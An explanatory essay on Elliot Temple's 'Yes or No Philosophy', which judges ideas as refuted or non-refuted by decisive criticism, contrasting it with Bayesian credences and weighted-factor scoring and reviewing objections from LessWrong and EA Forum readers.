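# Elliot Temple's "Yes or No Philosophy": judging ideas as refuted or non-refuted instead of by degrees of belief

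## What Temple proposes and which practices it opposes

Yes or No Philosophy is Elliot Temple's theory of how to judge ideas. Temple writes in the tradition of Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher of science who held that scientists can refute a theory but never prove one. In Temple's theory, an idea is either refuted or non-refuted for a particular purpose, which can be a goal, a problem or a question. An idea is refuted when somebody knows a decisive criticism of it, which is an argument incompatible with the claim that the idea succeeds at its purpose. Otherwise it is non-refuted. Temple gives ideas no scores, weights or degrees of belief. Either verdict can change when new arguments turn up.

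In the discussion of *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* (2026), Temple illustrates this with somebody shopping for a house. A large yard is a point in a house's favour, but the buyer can agree that the yard is large and still turn the house down without contradiction. If the buyer needs at least four bedrooms and the house has three, however, the buyer cannot accept that count and still think the house will do. Most people reason with both kinds of argument and give the first kind some weight, but Temple thinks it has no logical weight.

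### Credences and weighted scores

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Bayesian updating means using Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability theory, to revise a credence in light of new evidence.

Barrel A holds four white balls and one black. Barrel B holds one white and four black. Somebody picks a barrel by tossing a coin, so the credence that it is barrel A starts at 0.5, and then draws a ball from it blind. The ball is white. To find the new credence, multiply each barrel's starting credence by the chance of drawing white from that barrel, then divide barrel A's result by the total for both:

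P(A | white) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

Counting gives the same answer. All ten balls were equally likely to be drawn, and four of the five white ones are in barrel A. If the ball is put back and a second draw from the same barrel is also white, the credence rises to about 0.94. If the second ball is black, the credence returns to 0.5.

In Bayesian terms, the first white ball supports the claim that this is barrel A. Rosenbaum (2020), a student of Temple's, gives the Bayesian definition of support as P(X|Y) > P(X) in *What is the standard view about how to judge ideas?*. Evidence Y supports claim X when X is more probable given Y than without it. Rosenbaum also describes the looser version that people use without numbers, in which each inconclusive argument for an idea strengthens the case for believing it and each argument against it weakens that case.

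Barrel B remains possible after the white draw because it also holds a white ball. If its five balls had all been black, the same formula would have given it a credence of exactly zero, and the draw would have refuted it. Bayesian updating therefore already includes refutation as the extreme case of a graded process. Temple wants to judge ideas only as refuted or non-refuted, without the degrees in between.

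Temple objects to judging a claim by a quantity, such as an amount of support, not to the figure of 80% itself. When a reader raised the point, Temple (2017), in *Yes or No Philosophy*, compared a claim about the odds of a die roll to the claim that a cow weighs 500 pounds. Each claim mentions a quantity, but the verdict on each is still a plain yes. Much of the later dispute is about whether anyone can separate a quantity within a claim from a quantity used to judge it. Temple's opponents in that dispute are mostly rationalist readers, the participants in the forum LessWrong and overlapping communities, many of whom treat Bayesian reasoning as the standard of rationality.

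Weighted scoring is a similar habit applied to decisions. The chooser rates each option on each factor, multiplies each rating by the factor's importance, and adds the results into a single total. The EA Forum's *Weighted factor models* is a guide to the technique for effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. It describes uses ranging from choosing a country for a charity's programme to choosing a career. Temple objects that the factors are amounts of different kinds of thing, and no general rule converts them into amounts of one thing.

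### What Temple takes from Popper

Popper called his position critical rationalism. It holds that knowledge grows by guessing and by criticising the guesses, not by supporting or proving them. It starts from fallibilism, the view that any idea may be mistaken and nobody can guarantee otherwise. Temple holds a strong form of fallibilism. In *My Experience with My Debate Policy*, Temple writes, "We can never correctly have 100% certainty about anything," and applies this to fallibilism too. A guarantee of being 99% right is no easier to get, since whatever backs it would need its own guarantee.

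Popper argued that people learn without guarantees, through conjecture and refutation. They guess a theory, from any source, deduce predictions from it, and discard the theory if experience contradicts those predictions. Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, stresses that this account of science uses only deductive inference.

That leaves no role for induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to general rules or to predictions about unobserved cases. Popper argued that nobody can justify such an inference, and Temple objects that nobody has specified how to make one. Every black raven seen so far fits the rule "all ravens are black", but fits "all ravens are black until next Tuesday" just as well. Infinitely many patterns fit any set of data, and Temple reports asking defenders of induction for years which ones a person should induce, and why, without getting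 an answer that includes a worked example. The usual reply is to take the simplest pattern, and Temple then asks for the rule for measuring simplicity. Popper's rejection of induction is the most disputed part of his philosophy, and the title of Norton's chapter indicates how that philosopher of science thinks it has fared.

Popper rejected justification as well as induction. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he denied that anyone can justify a theory, in the sense of giving positive reasons for believing that it is true. He wrote that a theory that has resisted every effort to overthrow it may well be false, but that it deserves serious consideration and perhaps even tentative belief. Whether criticism can fully replace justification is an open question even among specialists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* article ends by suggesting that the success or failure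 of the project is still to be judged.

Temple uses the ravens to explain the underlying logical asymmetry. The theory that all ravens are black implies that any given raven is black, so seeing a white one validly refutes it. Seeing a million black ravens doesn't prove the theory, even though it predicted every one correctly, because the next raven could be white.

The observer may have made a mistake about the white bird, which might not be a raven at all. The asymmetry still holds, because it concerns what follows once a person accepts the observation. Anyone who accepts the white raven has to give up the theory, while accepting the million black ones leaves a person free to hold the theory or deny it. Temple adds that being compatible with a theory means very little, since a purple hamster and a red tree are both compatible with "all ravens are black".

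A Bayesian can accept all of this. An undoubted white raven reduces the credence in "all ravens are black" to zero, just as a white ball would rule out an all-black barrel B. Bayesians disagree with Temple about the million black ravens. A reader of *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* objected that each black raven makes it slightly more likely that the next one will be black. Temple's point that a white one could still exist does not contradict this, since "more likely" is a weaker claim than "proved". The raven asymmetry alone therefore cannot show that credences are mistaken. Temple needs a separate argument that raising a probability short of proof accomplishes nothing.

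### Where Temple parts from Popper and Deutsch

Temple's other main source is David Deutsch, a physicist who defends Popper's philosophy in *The Fabric of Reality* and *The Beginning of Infinity*. Popper, Deutsch and Temple all reject supporting arguments, but Temple thinks the other two didn't take this rejection far enough.

Popper distinguished positive arguments from negative ones and preferred the negative. Temple distinguishes decisive arguments from indecisive ones, and considers this the issue Popper missed. A decisive argument for an idea would have to show that the idea cannot fail, and a fallibilist does not expect to find one. Even a thousand good features cannot show that an aeroplane will not crash, because one mistake in the engine can still cause a crash. A decisive argument against an idea is much easier to find, since one fault is often enough. Most or all decisive arguments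 are therefore criticisms. On this account, Popper was right to prefer criticism, but largely because criticisms are more likely to be decisive.

In practice, Temple differs from critical rationalists over weak criticisms. "The house is an ugly colour" is a negative argument, but a buyer can accept it and still buy the house. Temple treats this criticism as critical rationalists treat weak support, giving it no force until someone says what the buyer's purpose requires and shows that the colour causes a failure. According to an unofficial glossary of Temple's work, the CF Dictionary's *Core CF Concepts*, critical rationalism still allows negative arguments "partial effectiveness", while Temple allows them none. More generally, Temple says in the introduction to a course on the subject, transcribed by Rosenbaum (2019) in *ET's YESNO Intro video (transcript)*, that Popper and Deutsch make some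 of the mistakes the course criticises, and two of the course's articles quote from their books to show it.

Popper's own text partly supports this. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he gives theories a "degree of corroboration", which depends on the severity of the tests they have passed. He insisted that this degree is not a probability and does not predict future performance, so it is not a credence, but it is still a degree. In an appendix to the English edition, he also gave a formula for it, with values from −1 up to at most +1. Evidence that contradicts a hypothesis scores −1, and evidence that merely undermines it scores between −1 and 0. Those intermediate scores represent partial criticism, which Temple wants to abolish. The main argument of Popper's book is closer to Temple's view, though, because it treats a refutation as a contradiction between a theory and an accepted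 statement of observation, and contradictions have no degrees.

Deutsch's case is less clear-cut. He asks for explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change their details without spoiling them, and that sounds like a matter of degree. Temple takes a milder view than Deutsch of people who believe in supporting arguments. He recalls an argument from about 2013 in which Deutsch maintained that all such people are at bottom infallibilists, who believe in knowledge beyond error. Temple disagreed and offered the people on LessWrong as a counterexample, since they believe in support but also believe that they might be wrong. Temple therefore cannot win an argument against rationalist readers just by pointing out that certainty is impossible, because they already agree.

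### The writings, 2011 to 2026

Temple argued for Popper against Bayesian reasoning on LessWrong in 2011. Temple formally launched the yes-or-no theory on 29 July 2017, writing to three philosophy mailing lists, "I found and solved a mistake in Critical Rationalism," and linking to a short essay.

Temple had just spent a month on a paid course, also called Yes or No Philosophy, when the essay appeared. One reader of the announcement said the course cost $400 and declined to buy it. It has eighteen numbered parts and centers on a video of two and a half hours, with shorter pieces on the burden of proof, the stability of judgements and the views of people who disagree. In the introduction that Rosenbaum transcribed, Temple presents the theory as an original idea that builds partly on Popper and Deutsch. Temple says it opposes the belief, common among laymen and experts, that people should judge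 ideas by how much evidence and argument supports them.

Temple calls his wider philosophy Critical Fallibilism, and the yes-or-no method is its core. According to the CF Dictionary's *Fallible Ideas* entry, Critical Fallibilism dates from 2021 and developed from an earlier body of work, Fallible Ideas, which drew on Ayn Rand and William Godwin as well as Popper and Deutsch.

In 2022 Temple posted a long article on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Multi-Factor Decision Making Math*, which argues that adding up weighted scores does not work. In an introduction written for the forum, Temple claims that the problem with adding an apple's price to its deliciousness also affects anyone who updates a credence on several pieces of evidence.

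*Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms*, dated 14 April 2026 in Ghost's *Critical Fallibilism* listing, summarizes the whole position. Temple concedes that the flaws of induction and weighted scoring have long been well known, even to people who advocate those methods, and suggests that experts keep using them because they have largely given up on finding an alternative. Temple also says that many sympathetic readers like decisive criticisms and think them powerful, but believe there are too few of them for all of our reasoning.

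## How to judge a single idea

Temple judges an idea only together with a purpose and a context, because the same idea can succeed at one purpose and fail at another. The context is the situation and the background knowledge a person brings to it. "Go to McDonald's for a burger" succeeds if the purpose is to get lunch, but fails if the purpose is to get a gluten-free lunch or to learn knitting.

In *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms*, Temple lets nearly anything fill the three places. The idea can be a plan, an explanation or an answer, and the purpose can be several goals joined by "and". Purposes are ideas too, so a person can put a purpose in the idea's place and ask whether it serves a further purpose.

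### Testing an argument

A person judging an idea first states the idea, its purpose and its context, then considers the arguments one at a time. An argument is decisive if its premises, the background knowledge and the denial of its conclusion cannot all be true together. Otherwise, it is indecisive and does not affect the verdict.

Suppose somebody is hungry and wants restaurant food within five minutes' walk. "I'll go to McDonald's because it's close" fails the test, because a person can agree that McDonald's is close and still go elsewhere. "Burger King is more than five minutes' walk away" passes, because anyone who accepts both it and the purpose would contradict themselves by saying that Burger King will do.

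Temple does not mean deductive validity here, though this looks like its textbook definition. He told a LessWrong reader who guessed in 2026 that he did that hardly any argument people use on complicated questions is formally valid. He suggested asking whether a formal deduction would be possible in theory. It clearly would be for the Burger King argument, but the "it's close" argument would first need a premise about how close is close enough.

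### From "it's close" to "over a five-minute walk away"

Adding that premise is part of what Temple calls converting an argument. Many everyday arguments are both positive and indecisive, so they need to be made negative and decisive.

You can turn a positive argument into a negative one by criticising the rivals for lacking the trait it praises. "I'll go to McDonald's because their food tastes good" becomes "I won't go to Burger King because their food tastes bad." You can then check whether the new sentence is true. Someone who likes Burger King's food will see that it is false, and that taste was never a reason to prefer McDonald's.

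Someone can make a vague argument decisive by working out what would count as failure. The hungry person who says "it's close" has to decide what distance would be too far. If the answer is more than five minutes' walk, the argument becomes "I won't go to Burger King because it's over a five-minute walk away." The same criticism rules out every other restaurant beyond that distance. "Buns have gluten" similarly counts against a burger from McDonald's, Burger King or Wendy's, whether the goal is a gluten-free breakfast, lunch or dinner.

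Conversion also changes the argument's conclusion. "It's close" was a reason to go to McDonald's, but the converted argument only rules out Burger King. McDonald's still has to be within five minutes to pass, and a taco stand two minutes away would pass too.

Temple uses conversion to explain why loose arguments so often seem to work. In his view, many of them contain a good point that is badly expressed. He conjectures that any argument nobody can convert is wrong, though he thinks people can reasonably skip the conversion when little is at stake. The conjecture is bold, and he supports it with a few worked examples rather than a general argument.

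Answering a course question in *What's wrong with arguments having an amount of strength?*, Rosenbaum (2020) put the position more harshly: every argument is either decisive or worthless, and people who grade arguments by strength give themselves an excuse to stop thinking before they find out which. Temple asked "Why?" and later pointed out that Rosenbaum was assuming that negative arguments are binary. This criticism was fair, since the first half of the answer only restates the theory.

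Dufresne (2019), another student on the mailing list, gave the example in *Idea Support* of somebody thinking of marrying a person who is irresponsible with money. They list a hundred good things about the match and treat the money problem as a small deduction from the total. The problem can still end the marriage, however long the list is. If they had asked whether it was decisive, they might have looked for a fix, such as keeping their finances separate. Temple posted an early version of the method on LessWrong as *Popperian Decision making* (2011). In that version, a criticism rejects only the exact idea it addresses, and any change makes a new idea, so "marry and keep separate accounts" would be judged separately from the original plan.

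The example shows a temptation in scoring, but a careful scorer could avoid it by giving a marriage-ending flaw a huge negative weight. Temple told Dufresne that scores can be useful. Car rankings, for example, can help a buyer who knows what they measure and can explain why that measure suits the problem. Temple objects to making scores the basis of judgement.

A person judges an idea after a serious search for its faults. A non-refuted idea may still be wrong, but Temple would use it anyway because an idea not known to fail is preferable to one that is. The 2011 version made rejection much easier, since a person could reject an idea just for being confusing.

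### Why supporting arguments rarely pass

A single fact about distance refutes the idea of going to Burger King. The idea of going to McDonald's could still fail, like the aeroplane with a thousand good features. The restaurant might be closed or out of food, or something nobody has thought of might go wrong.

Temple grants that arguments from a universal premise are decisive. Anyone who accepts that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man must also accept that Socrates is mortal. But Temple says these arguments only move the problem to the universal premise, which is as hard to prove as "all ravens are black".

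But the same complaint applies to criticisms he accepts. "Buns have gluten" is also a universal premise, and a false one, since some bakers make gluten-free buns. If a criticism can be decisive given its premises, so can a supporting argument. Some ordinary supporting arguments are decisive. Seeing four bedrooms contradicts the claim that a house has fewer than four, and seeing one white raven establishes that white ravens exist.

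Temple's asymmetry between negative and positive arguments is better understood as a fact about purposes than as a law of logic. Most purposes people care about have many requirements, and it is easier to show that an idea fails one of them than that it meets them all. Temple's wording, that decisive positive arguments are "either rare or entirely inaccessible", allows this weaker reading.

### Criticisms can be wrong too

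One reader of the 2026 essay argued that decisive criticisms are as unattainable as proofs, because knowing that a criticism is decisive would require knowing that nobody could ever answer it. Temple replied that he meant "decisive" in the ordinary sense of settling an issue. The buyer who turned down the three-bedroom house may have miscounted or misunderstood their own goal. As with the white raven, the criticism is conclusive given its premises, which the buyer can always reconsider.

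The reader then argued that if "decisive" does not mean certain, it must mean likely enough, with a threshold at 80% or 90% or 99%, and that this is still a form of weighting. Temple answered that the test involves no likelihoods. A price of $100 is decisive against buying something on a $20 budget but not on a $200 budget.

Temple is right that a criticism can be decisive even when we are unsure of its premise. A three-bedroom house fails a buyer who needs four, whether the buyer is 60% or 99% sure of the count. The buyer's uncertainty is about how many bedrooms the house has, and it doesn't change the fact that three would be too few.

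The reader's better argument was that contradiction is symmetric. Suppose an estate agent lists a house as having four bedrooms, and a friend who visited counted three. Each claim contradicts the other, so the buyer needs some way to decide which to give up, and the reader thought the only way was to weigh them. Temple replied that weighing the two sides is one approach among others, and that he saw nothing about contradictions that requires numbers. He did not explain the alternative in that reply.

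Most of this method comes from Temple's other writings. A criticism is an idea, so people can criticise it too. If the friend mistook the fourth bedroom for a study, that is a decisive criticism of the friend's count, and the house is non-refuted again without anyone assigning a number to any idea. Saying only that the friend might have miscounted does not refute the count, because the count could still be right.

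This works whenever somebody can find a specific fault on one side. If nobody can, and there is no time to count the bedrooms, most people would ask whether friends or estate agents are more often right about such things. That means comparing how reliable the two sources are, and Temple did not show the reader how to avoid this. The reader was wrong that every contradiction needs weighing, but has a good case that this kind does.

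### The letter e and the blue paper

All of this depends on being able to recognise a good criticism. In the comments on *Popperian Decision making*, LessWrong member Yvain argued that Temple had put everything important into a black box labelled "criticize the idea".

Yvain imagined two computer programs. One accepts only ideas containing exactly five letter e's and criticises all others for having the wrong number. The other accepts only ideas printed on blue paper and criticises the rest. If the two programs proposed and criticised ideas by Temple's rules, they would settle on the first idea that met both conditions. They would have followed the procedure perfectly and got no closer to the truth. Yvain concluded that the procedure works only for reasoners who already criticise well, and that whatever makes them good at criticism is the real theory of knowledge.

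Temple did not answer Yvain directly, but he answered a similar point in the same thread. A commenter criticised his whole essay as "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read"). Temple dismissed this as generic because it would work equally well against any idea. The commenter joked that it would not work against an idea consisting of cute cat pictures. The joke reflected a problem that others in the thread credited to a member called Khoth. Somebody can always answer a good criticism with a bad one, so checking which criticisms remain unanswered does not show which ones are good.

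Temple proposed that people also guess at standards of criticism, usually starting with those of their culture, and improve them by criticism. For example, someone who knows about gardening can reject a standard because it gives the wrong answer about gardening. Temple said he had no proof either way about whether a reasoner who started with bad enough standards could get stuck. He thought humans need not worry, because their existing standards have already allowed scientific progress. His opponent agreed that people don't get stuck in practice, but said this was because they don't use Temple's method.

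The later test for decisiveness handles the two programs. An idea can contain six e's and still get somebody lunch, so the first program's objection is indecisive for that purpose. It would be decisive only for a purpose like solving a word puzzle that required five e's. But applying the test requires recognizing that the number of e's is irrelevant to getting lunch, and a program that could recognize this would already understand a good deal about lunch. The test narrows Yvain's black box to one task, recognizing when an argument contradicts a claim of success, but doesn't explain how to do it.

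Another commenter asked how a person can sort good ideas from bad and how a computer program can, and wanted an explanation that a programmer could use. An explanation in ordinary words is hard to check because it may hide difficult steps that instructions for a program would have to spell out.

Temple rejected part of the demand, saying that Popperians offer no rulebook and believe that no algorithm arrives at rational beliefs automatically. But he accepted that the theory should apply to programs, and said an artificial intelligence would need a conjecture generator, a criticism generator and a criticism evaluator. He thought a philosopher advising humans can leave out the details because humans have all three built in. He suggested that the program could make new conjectures by changing old ones slightly at random, and could use known criticisms as filters to avoid generating some bad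 ones. He did not know how large the changes should be or how to code the filters.

The commenter said that mathematics would be acceptable instead of code, and gave the example of the Solomonoff prior, a rule for assigning starting probabilities to hypotheses. No computer can calculate it exactly, but it is precisely defined and programmers can approximate it. Temple offered nothing comparable. His "criticism evaluator" is the same thing as Yvain's black box. His theory is therefore less complete than he suggests, though this does not make his advice to humans wrong, since people can follow a recipe without knowing how their taste buds work.

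### Non-refuted as a kind of justification

In another LessWrong thread from 2011, a reader asked how different Temple's position was from the one he attacked. The reader's argument was that if people should act on a theory because no criticism of it stands, then the absence of standing criticism justifies acting on it. Temple would then have replaced degrees of justification with all-or-nothing justification.

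The charge matters because Temple rejects justification on the grounds that it leads to a regress. If every theory needs another theory to justify it, the chain never ends unless somebody stops at an arbitrary assumption or argues in a circle. He thinks that giving the theory a probability doesn't avoid this problem, because a 99% guarantee is no easier to get than a full one.

The reader tried to start the same regress against Temple by asking why people should act only on unrefuted theories. Temple answered that all the other options have known flaws, and invited the reader to keep going. He didn't mind the word "justification", which he noted Deutsch uses in a dialogue in *The Fabric of Reality*, but he wanted to avoid any requirement that generates the regress.

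Academic critical rationalists take a similar approach. Miller (2007), a philosopher at the University of Warwick, argues in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction* that it is a mistake to think justification "in any degree" is central to rationality. He considers the question of what theories are based on insoluble, and would instead ask how to expose their shortcomings.

Temple gives a positive reason for choosing a non-refuted idea, but that reason does not show that the idea is true or likely to be true. It also does not lead to a regress of justifications, because Temple does not require people to justify an idea before they use it.

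Bayesians can escape the regress in the same way. One commenter on *Popperian Decision making* suggested that they treat their basic assumptions as conjectures that have so far stood up to criticism, which is how Temple treats logic. Temple replied that anyone who applies Popper's ideas to their foundations will find that those ideas reject building on foundations at all. This doesn't show that the assumptions are false. If nobody has to justify a starting point, the regress gives no reason to prefer Temple's to the Bayesians'.

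Another difficulty is that "non-refuted" covers both a theory that has withstood a century of criticism and one that somebody thought of this morning. Temple asks people to look for errors before they reach a verdict, but the label doesn't show how hard they looked. In the 2011 comments, he said that ideas are more trustworthy, in an everyday sense, the more people have improved them, because they contain fewer mistakes, though nobody knows how many remain. "More trustworthy" is a matter of degree, which fits poorly with a theory that has only two verdicts.

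### Choosing the purpose to fit the favourite

A reader in 2026 returned to the restaurant example and imagined somebody who already feels sure which restaurant is best before applying Temple's method. They may adjust the purpose until it excludes every other restaurant, in which case the method has contributed nothing. Or they may state the purpose honestly, find that it excludes their favourite, follow the method anyway and regret missing the better meal. The reader thought that clarifying the purpose is nearly all of the difficulty in a decision, and that the rest is trivial deduction.

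Temple asked where the feeling about the best restaurant came from. In his view, only guessing and criticism could have produced it. He made this claim more generally to Dufresne in 2019, adapting a programmers' joke to say that any sufficiently complicated thinking based on support contains a bad, informal version of half of critical rationalism. He also told the 2026 reader that people rationalise their existing conclusions whatever method they use.

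The last point is fair, since anybody can rig a weighted score by adjusting the weights. The claim about intuition is less helpful, because if every successful judgement counts as unconscious criticism, whatever method the person thinks they are using, no success by a rival method could count against Temple.

His own theory has a better answer, which is that people can criticise purposes. Suppose McDonald's is four minutes away and Burger King is six, and a person who prefers McDonald's says they won't walk more than five minutes. A friend can ask what goes wrong at six. If the person has to be back at work by one o'clock and a six-minute walk would make them late, the limit serves a further purpose and survives the criticism. If nothing goes wrong, the friend has shown that the person chose the limit to favour McDonald's. The friend could do this only because the person had stated the limit.

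The reader is still right that the hard part is choosing a purpose. Deciding what lunch is for can take much more skill than working out that six is more than five. Temple himself says that choosing a purpose often takes creativity, and his test applies only after somebody has proposed one.

### Truth as success at a purpose

Temple told the same reader that truth, too, is success at a purpose, not a separate evaluation that might give a different answer. On this view, "2+2=4" is true for the purpose of obeying the laws of arithmetic and false as an answer to "What color is the sky?"

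The reader asked whether "2+2=5" is then true for the purpose of not obeying the laws of arithmetic. Temple said yes, because it is a true answer to the question "What is a math equation which does not obey the laws of arithmetic?" A made-up story can likewise be a true answer when somebody asks for an entertaining one.

The reader took this to show that Temple was using "true" in a different sense. In the usual sense, a statement is true if it corresponds with reality, and that definition doesn't include a purpose. "2+2=5" is false in this sense even when it is the right answer to a trick question. Temple replied that his conception was the standard one, explained better. When somebody says it rained yesterday, the purpose is to describe the weather accurately to a listener who will understand, and this is so obvious that nobody mentions it. The purpose becomes worth mentioning in unusual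 cases, such as when two spies talk about rain in code. The reader answered that the code changes what the spies mean, and that their meaning is then true or false in the usual way.

The reader also saw a problem with the test of decisiveness, which relies on the idea that two statements cannot both be true. If truth always depends on a purpose, the test needs a purpose too. If that purpose is to be an example from a list, an argument and the denial of its conclusion can both succeed, as long as both are on the list. Temple replied that a sentence on such a list is only a string of words and no longer works as an argument. He said the purpose in his definition is logical correctness, and that he was using "contradiction" in the normal way.

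That reply makes the test work by returning to the ordinary notion of truth, which the reader had asked for. Temple's examples can also easily be put in ordinary terms, since it is true in the usual sense that the equation "2+2=5" breaks the laws of arithmetic and that Burger King is too far away for this lunch. A person can judge whether ideas succeed at their purposes, test every criticism as Temple recommends, and still believe that "2+2=5" is simply false.

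## How to choose between options with several factors

Someone choosing a pet may care about its price, cuteness and size. Temple works through such choices in his 2022 Effective Altruism Forum article. He uses a small table in which A, B and C are the options, x, y and z are the factors, and more of every factor is better.

| | Factor x | Factor y | Factor z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 3 | 8 | 5 |
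| Option B | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Option C | 4 | 6 | 7 |

B has the most x, A has the most y and C has the most z. Picking a single winner requires combining x, y and z somehow.

### Why Temple rejects the sum

The winner can depend on the exchange rate. If all three columns are dollars earned from parts of a project, the totals are $16, $12 and $17, and C wins. If y and z are in yen, at 100 yen to the dollar, the totals are $3.13, $9.03 and $4.13, and B wins.

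Temple argues that price, cuteness and size have no exchange rate like the one between dollars and yen, which are both money. If an option is worth 3x + 8y + 5z, with a variable for each factor, algebra can't reduce that to one term, just as three pounds of bacon and two apples can't be added into a single quantity. Reducing three factors to one takes two conversion rates, and reducing seven takes six. He allows that some rates exist in narrow contexts. For example, someone who cares only about calories can convert between bacon and apples, since both contain them.

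Weighted scoring compares factors by converting each one into points of general goodness. Temple thinks this hides the problem of how to convert between factors. Suppose a unit of cuteness is worth two points and a unit of friendliness is worth four. Then one unit of friendliness is worth two of cuteness, but a person who couldn't make that comparison directly has no better reason to accept it after converting both to points. Temple also asks whether a used car that is "pretty good" on price and "pretty good" on safety should get the same points for both. He suspects that people adjust the weights until the totals look reasonable, which means that they formed their opinion some other way. His example is college rankings, whose compilers already believe that Harvard is good and then give high weights to whatever Harvard does well.

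People who use weighted scoring know about some of these difficulties. A LessWrong guide, *How to choose a goddess using a spreadsheet*, recommends anchoring each factor's scale with reference points that cover its whole range and come from outside the options being compared. That gives scores a stable meaning within one factor, but it doesn't provide a way to convert between factors, such as dollars and cuteness.

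Rescaling the columns is also a problem, because the winner can depend on the method used. Suppose x matters 2.25 times as much as y or z, a weight invented for this example. If the chooser divides each figure by the largest in its column, C beats B by 2.75 to 2.66. If the chooser instead sets the worst figure in each column to 0 and the best to 1, B beats C by 2.25 to 2.09. A careful scorer would reply that weights are meaningful only relative to a scale, so they have to be chosen again when the scale changes. That still leaves many scales to choose from. Vafaei (2021) tested six rescaling techniques with four well-known decision methods and noted that the field still lacked frameworks for assessing the techniques. *Your tools aren't perfect*, a guide for effective altruists, warns that Z-scores, which measure how far a figure is from the average, introduce new problems.

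Temple then tries multiplying the factors, which gives 120xyz for A, 18xyz for B and 168xyz for C. Each result is now a single term, but if the factors were area, time and weight, its unit would be the acre-hour-gram, which has no clear use.

Temple dismisses these products a little quickly. Switching x from dollars to cents multiplies all three by 100 and doesn't change their ranking, so a product can rank options without an exchange rate between units. An EA Forum post recommends a similar method, the weighted geometric mean, because a high score on one factor then does less to make up for a score near zero on another. The product still contains a value judgement, though, since it treats doubling x as exactly as good as doubling y. Sometimes the subject matter justifies that, as when one EA Forum commenter multiplies the number of individuals a project would help by its chance of success.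 The commenter also asks, much as Temple would, what the conversion rate between years of healthy life and a percentage chance could possibly be.

### Pass or fail on every factor

Temple also multiplies factors, but only after converting each one to a 1 for pass or a 0 for fail. The dividing line is a breakpoint, the value at which a difference in amount changes failure to success. If a student needs 87 on a test to pass the class, 86 fails, while 87 and 95 both pass.

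Temple sets no breakpoints for his table, so suppose, for illustration, that the chooser needs at least 4 of x, 5 of y and 5 of z.

| | x ≥ 4 | y ≥ 5 | z ≥ 5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only C passes. A's large amount of y can't make up for its shortage of x, because ones on other factors can't cancel a zero. *Surrogate Weight Research* uses the decision-analysis term "compensatory" for weighted sums, because a superior result on one criterion can offset a poor one on another. Methods that use thresholds or vetoes, including Temple's, are non-compensatory.

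Turning a price into a pass or a fail is also a conversion, but Temple considers it a much easier one. "Is it under $20?" has a correct answer for any price, and answering it doesn't require comparing price with cuteness. The conversion is meant to discard information. If C's z were 6.8 instead of 7, its verdict would stay the same, whereas a weighted total changes with every small correction.

Exact breakpoints are often hard to find. In his course, Temple suggests treating a breakpoint as a grey area, such as 100 plus or minus 20, and choosing options outside it. C's x is exactly 4, so a cautious chooser would recheck that figure.

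Temple later found support in the work of Eliyahu Goldratt, a management theorist. Goldratt proposed deciding whether to buy a boat by listing the drawbacks, looking for a solution to each, and buying only if every drawback had one. Temple reads this as multiplying ones and zeros, where a solved drawback counts as one and an unsolved drawback as zero, so a single unsolved drawback makes the total zero. He also takes from Goldratt the idea that most parts of a working system have spare capacity, so a person should be demanding about the few bottlenecks and only require everything else to be good enough.

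### When nothing passes, or several options do

If the chooser needs at least 5 of x and keeps the other requirements, no option passes. If 3 of x is enough, both A and C pass.

Temple's *Popperian Decision making* (2011) rejects every idea in a tie, because each should have explained what was wrong with its rivals and none did. The person then has no ideas left, so they think of more or become less ambitious. Someone who must act now can propose "I need to do something, so I will do..." and fill in whatever they like, because the existing criticisms don't apply to this new idea. If they then find a fault with it, they lower their ambitions again. This rule gets people out of a deadlock, but it gives no reason to fill in one option rather than another.

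His later advice is more sensible. If several options pass, he says you can use any of them, since they all work, or adopt a more ambitious purpose that fewer of them meet. If none passes, you can look for more options, adopt an easier purpose, or give up and do something else. In 2026 he told a LessWrong reader that maximising one factor among the options that pass is also mostly fine. This creates no exchange-rate problem because it only multiplies a single ordinary quantity by ones and zeros.

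The tie between A and C can be broken either way. C wins if the chooser raises the requirement for z to 6, and A wins if the chooser instead raises the requirement for y to 7. C also wins if the chooser maximises x or z, and A wins if the chooser maximises y. So the result depends on which factor the chooser is stricter about, and picking A means giving up one unit of x and two of z to get two more of y. Sometimes a criticism settles the choice, for example that y beyond 5 is of no use to anybody. But if more y and more z would both do some good, the chooser has to make the kind of trade-off that the method was supposed to avoid, and Temple supplies no procedure for it. The same problem arises when no option passes, because the chooser has to decide which requirements to relax. Relaxing x to 4 lets C pass, while relaxing y to 1 and z to 2 lets B pass.

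Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, described much of this procedure decades earlier. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he proposed that people divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and search until they find a satisfactory one. He allowed for outcomes with several parts that the chooser cannot compare, each with its own threshold. He also suggested that thresholds rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. Simon later named this satisficing. He argued that people do it because they lack the information and computing power to find the best option, whereas Temple thinks adding up unlike factors would fail with any amount of computing power. Temple acknowledges the overlap, and his main addition to Simon's account is the argument against combining unlike factors.

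He also pointed the 2026 reader to elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky described in a 1972 paper of that name. A person picks a desirable feature, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option is left. More important features are more likely to be picked. The order can change which option is left. Somebody who first demands 5 of x is left with B, while somebody who first demands 5 of y keeps A and C, and then is left with C after demanding 6 of z. Temple's chooser applies every requirement, so the order doesn't affect the verdict. Tversky meant his theory to describe how people choose, and warned that it doesn't ensure that the options people keep are better than those they drop.

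Decision Science News' *Strategies for decision making* includes an even simpler rule, the lexicographic rule, under which you choose the option that is best on the most important factor and look at the next factor only to break ties. With Temple's table, you would choose B if x is the most important factor, A if y is, and C if z is.

### Mediocre options and gradual trade-offs

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, who had only skimmed the article, thought the method would reliably select mediocre projects, with no red flags but nothing amazing about them. If an invented option D, at (4, 60, 70), is added to the table, it scores 1, the same as C, even though D is far better.

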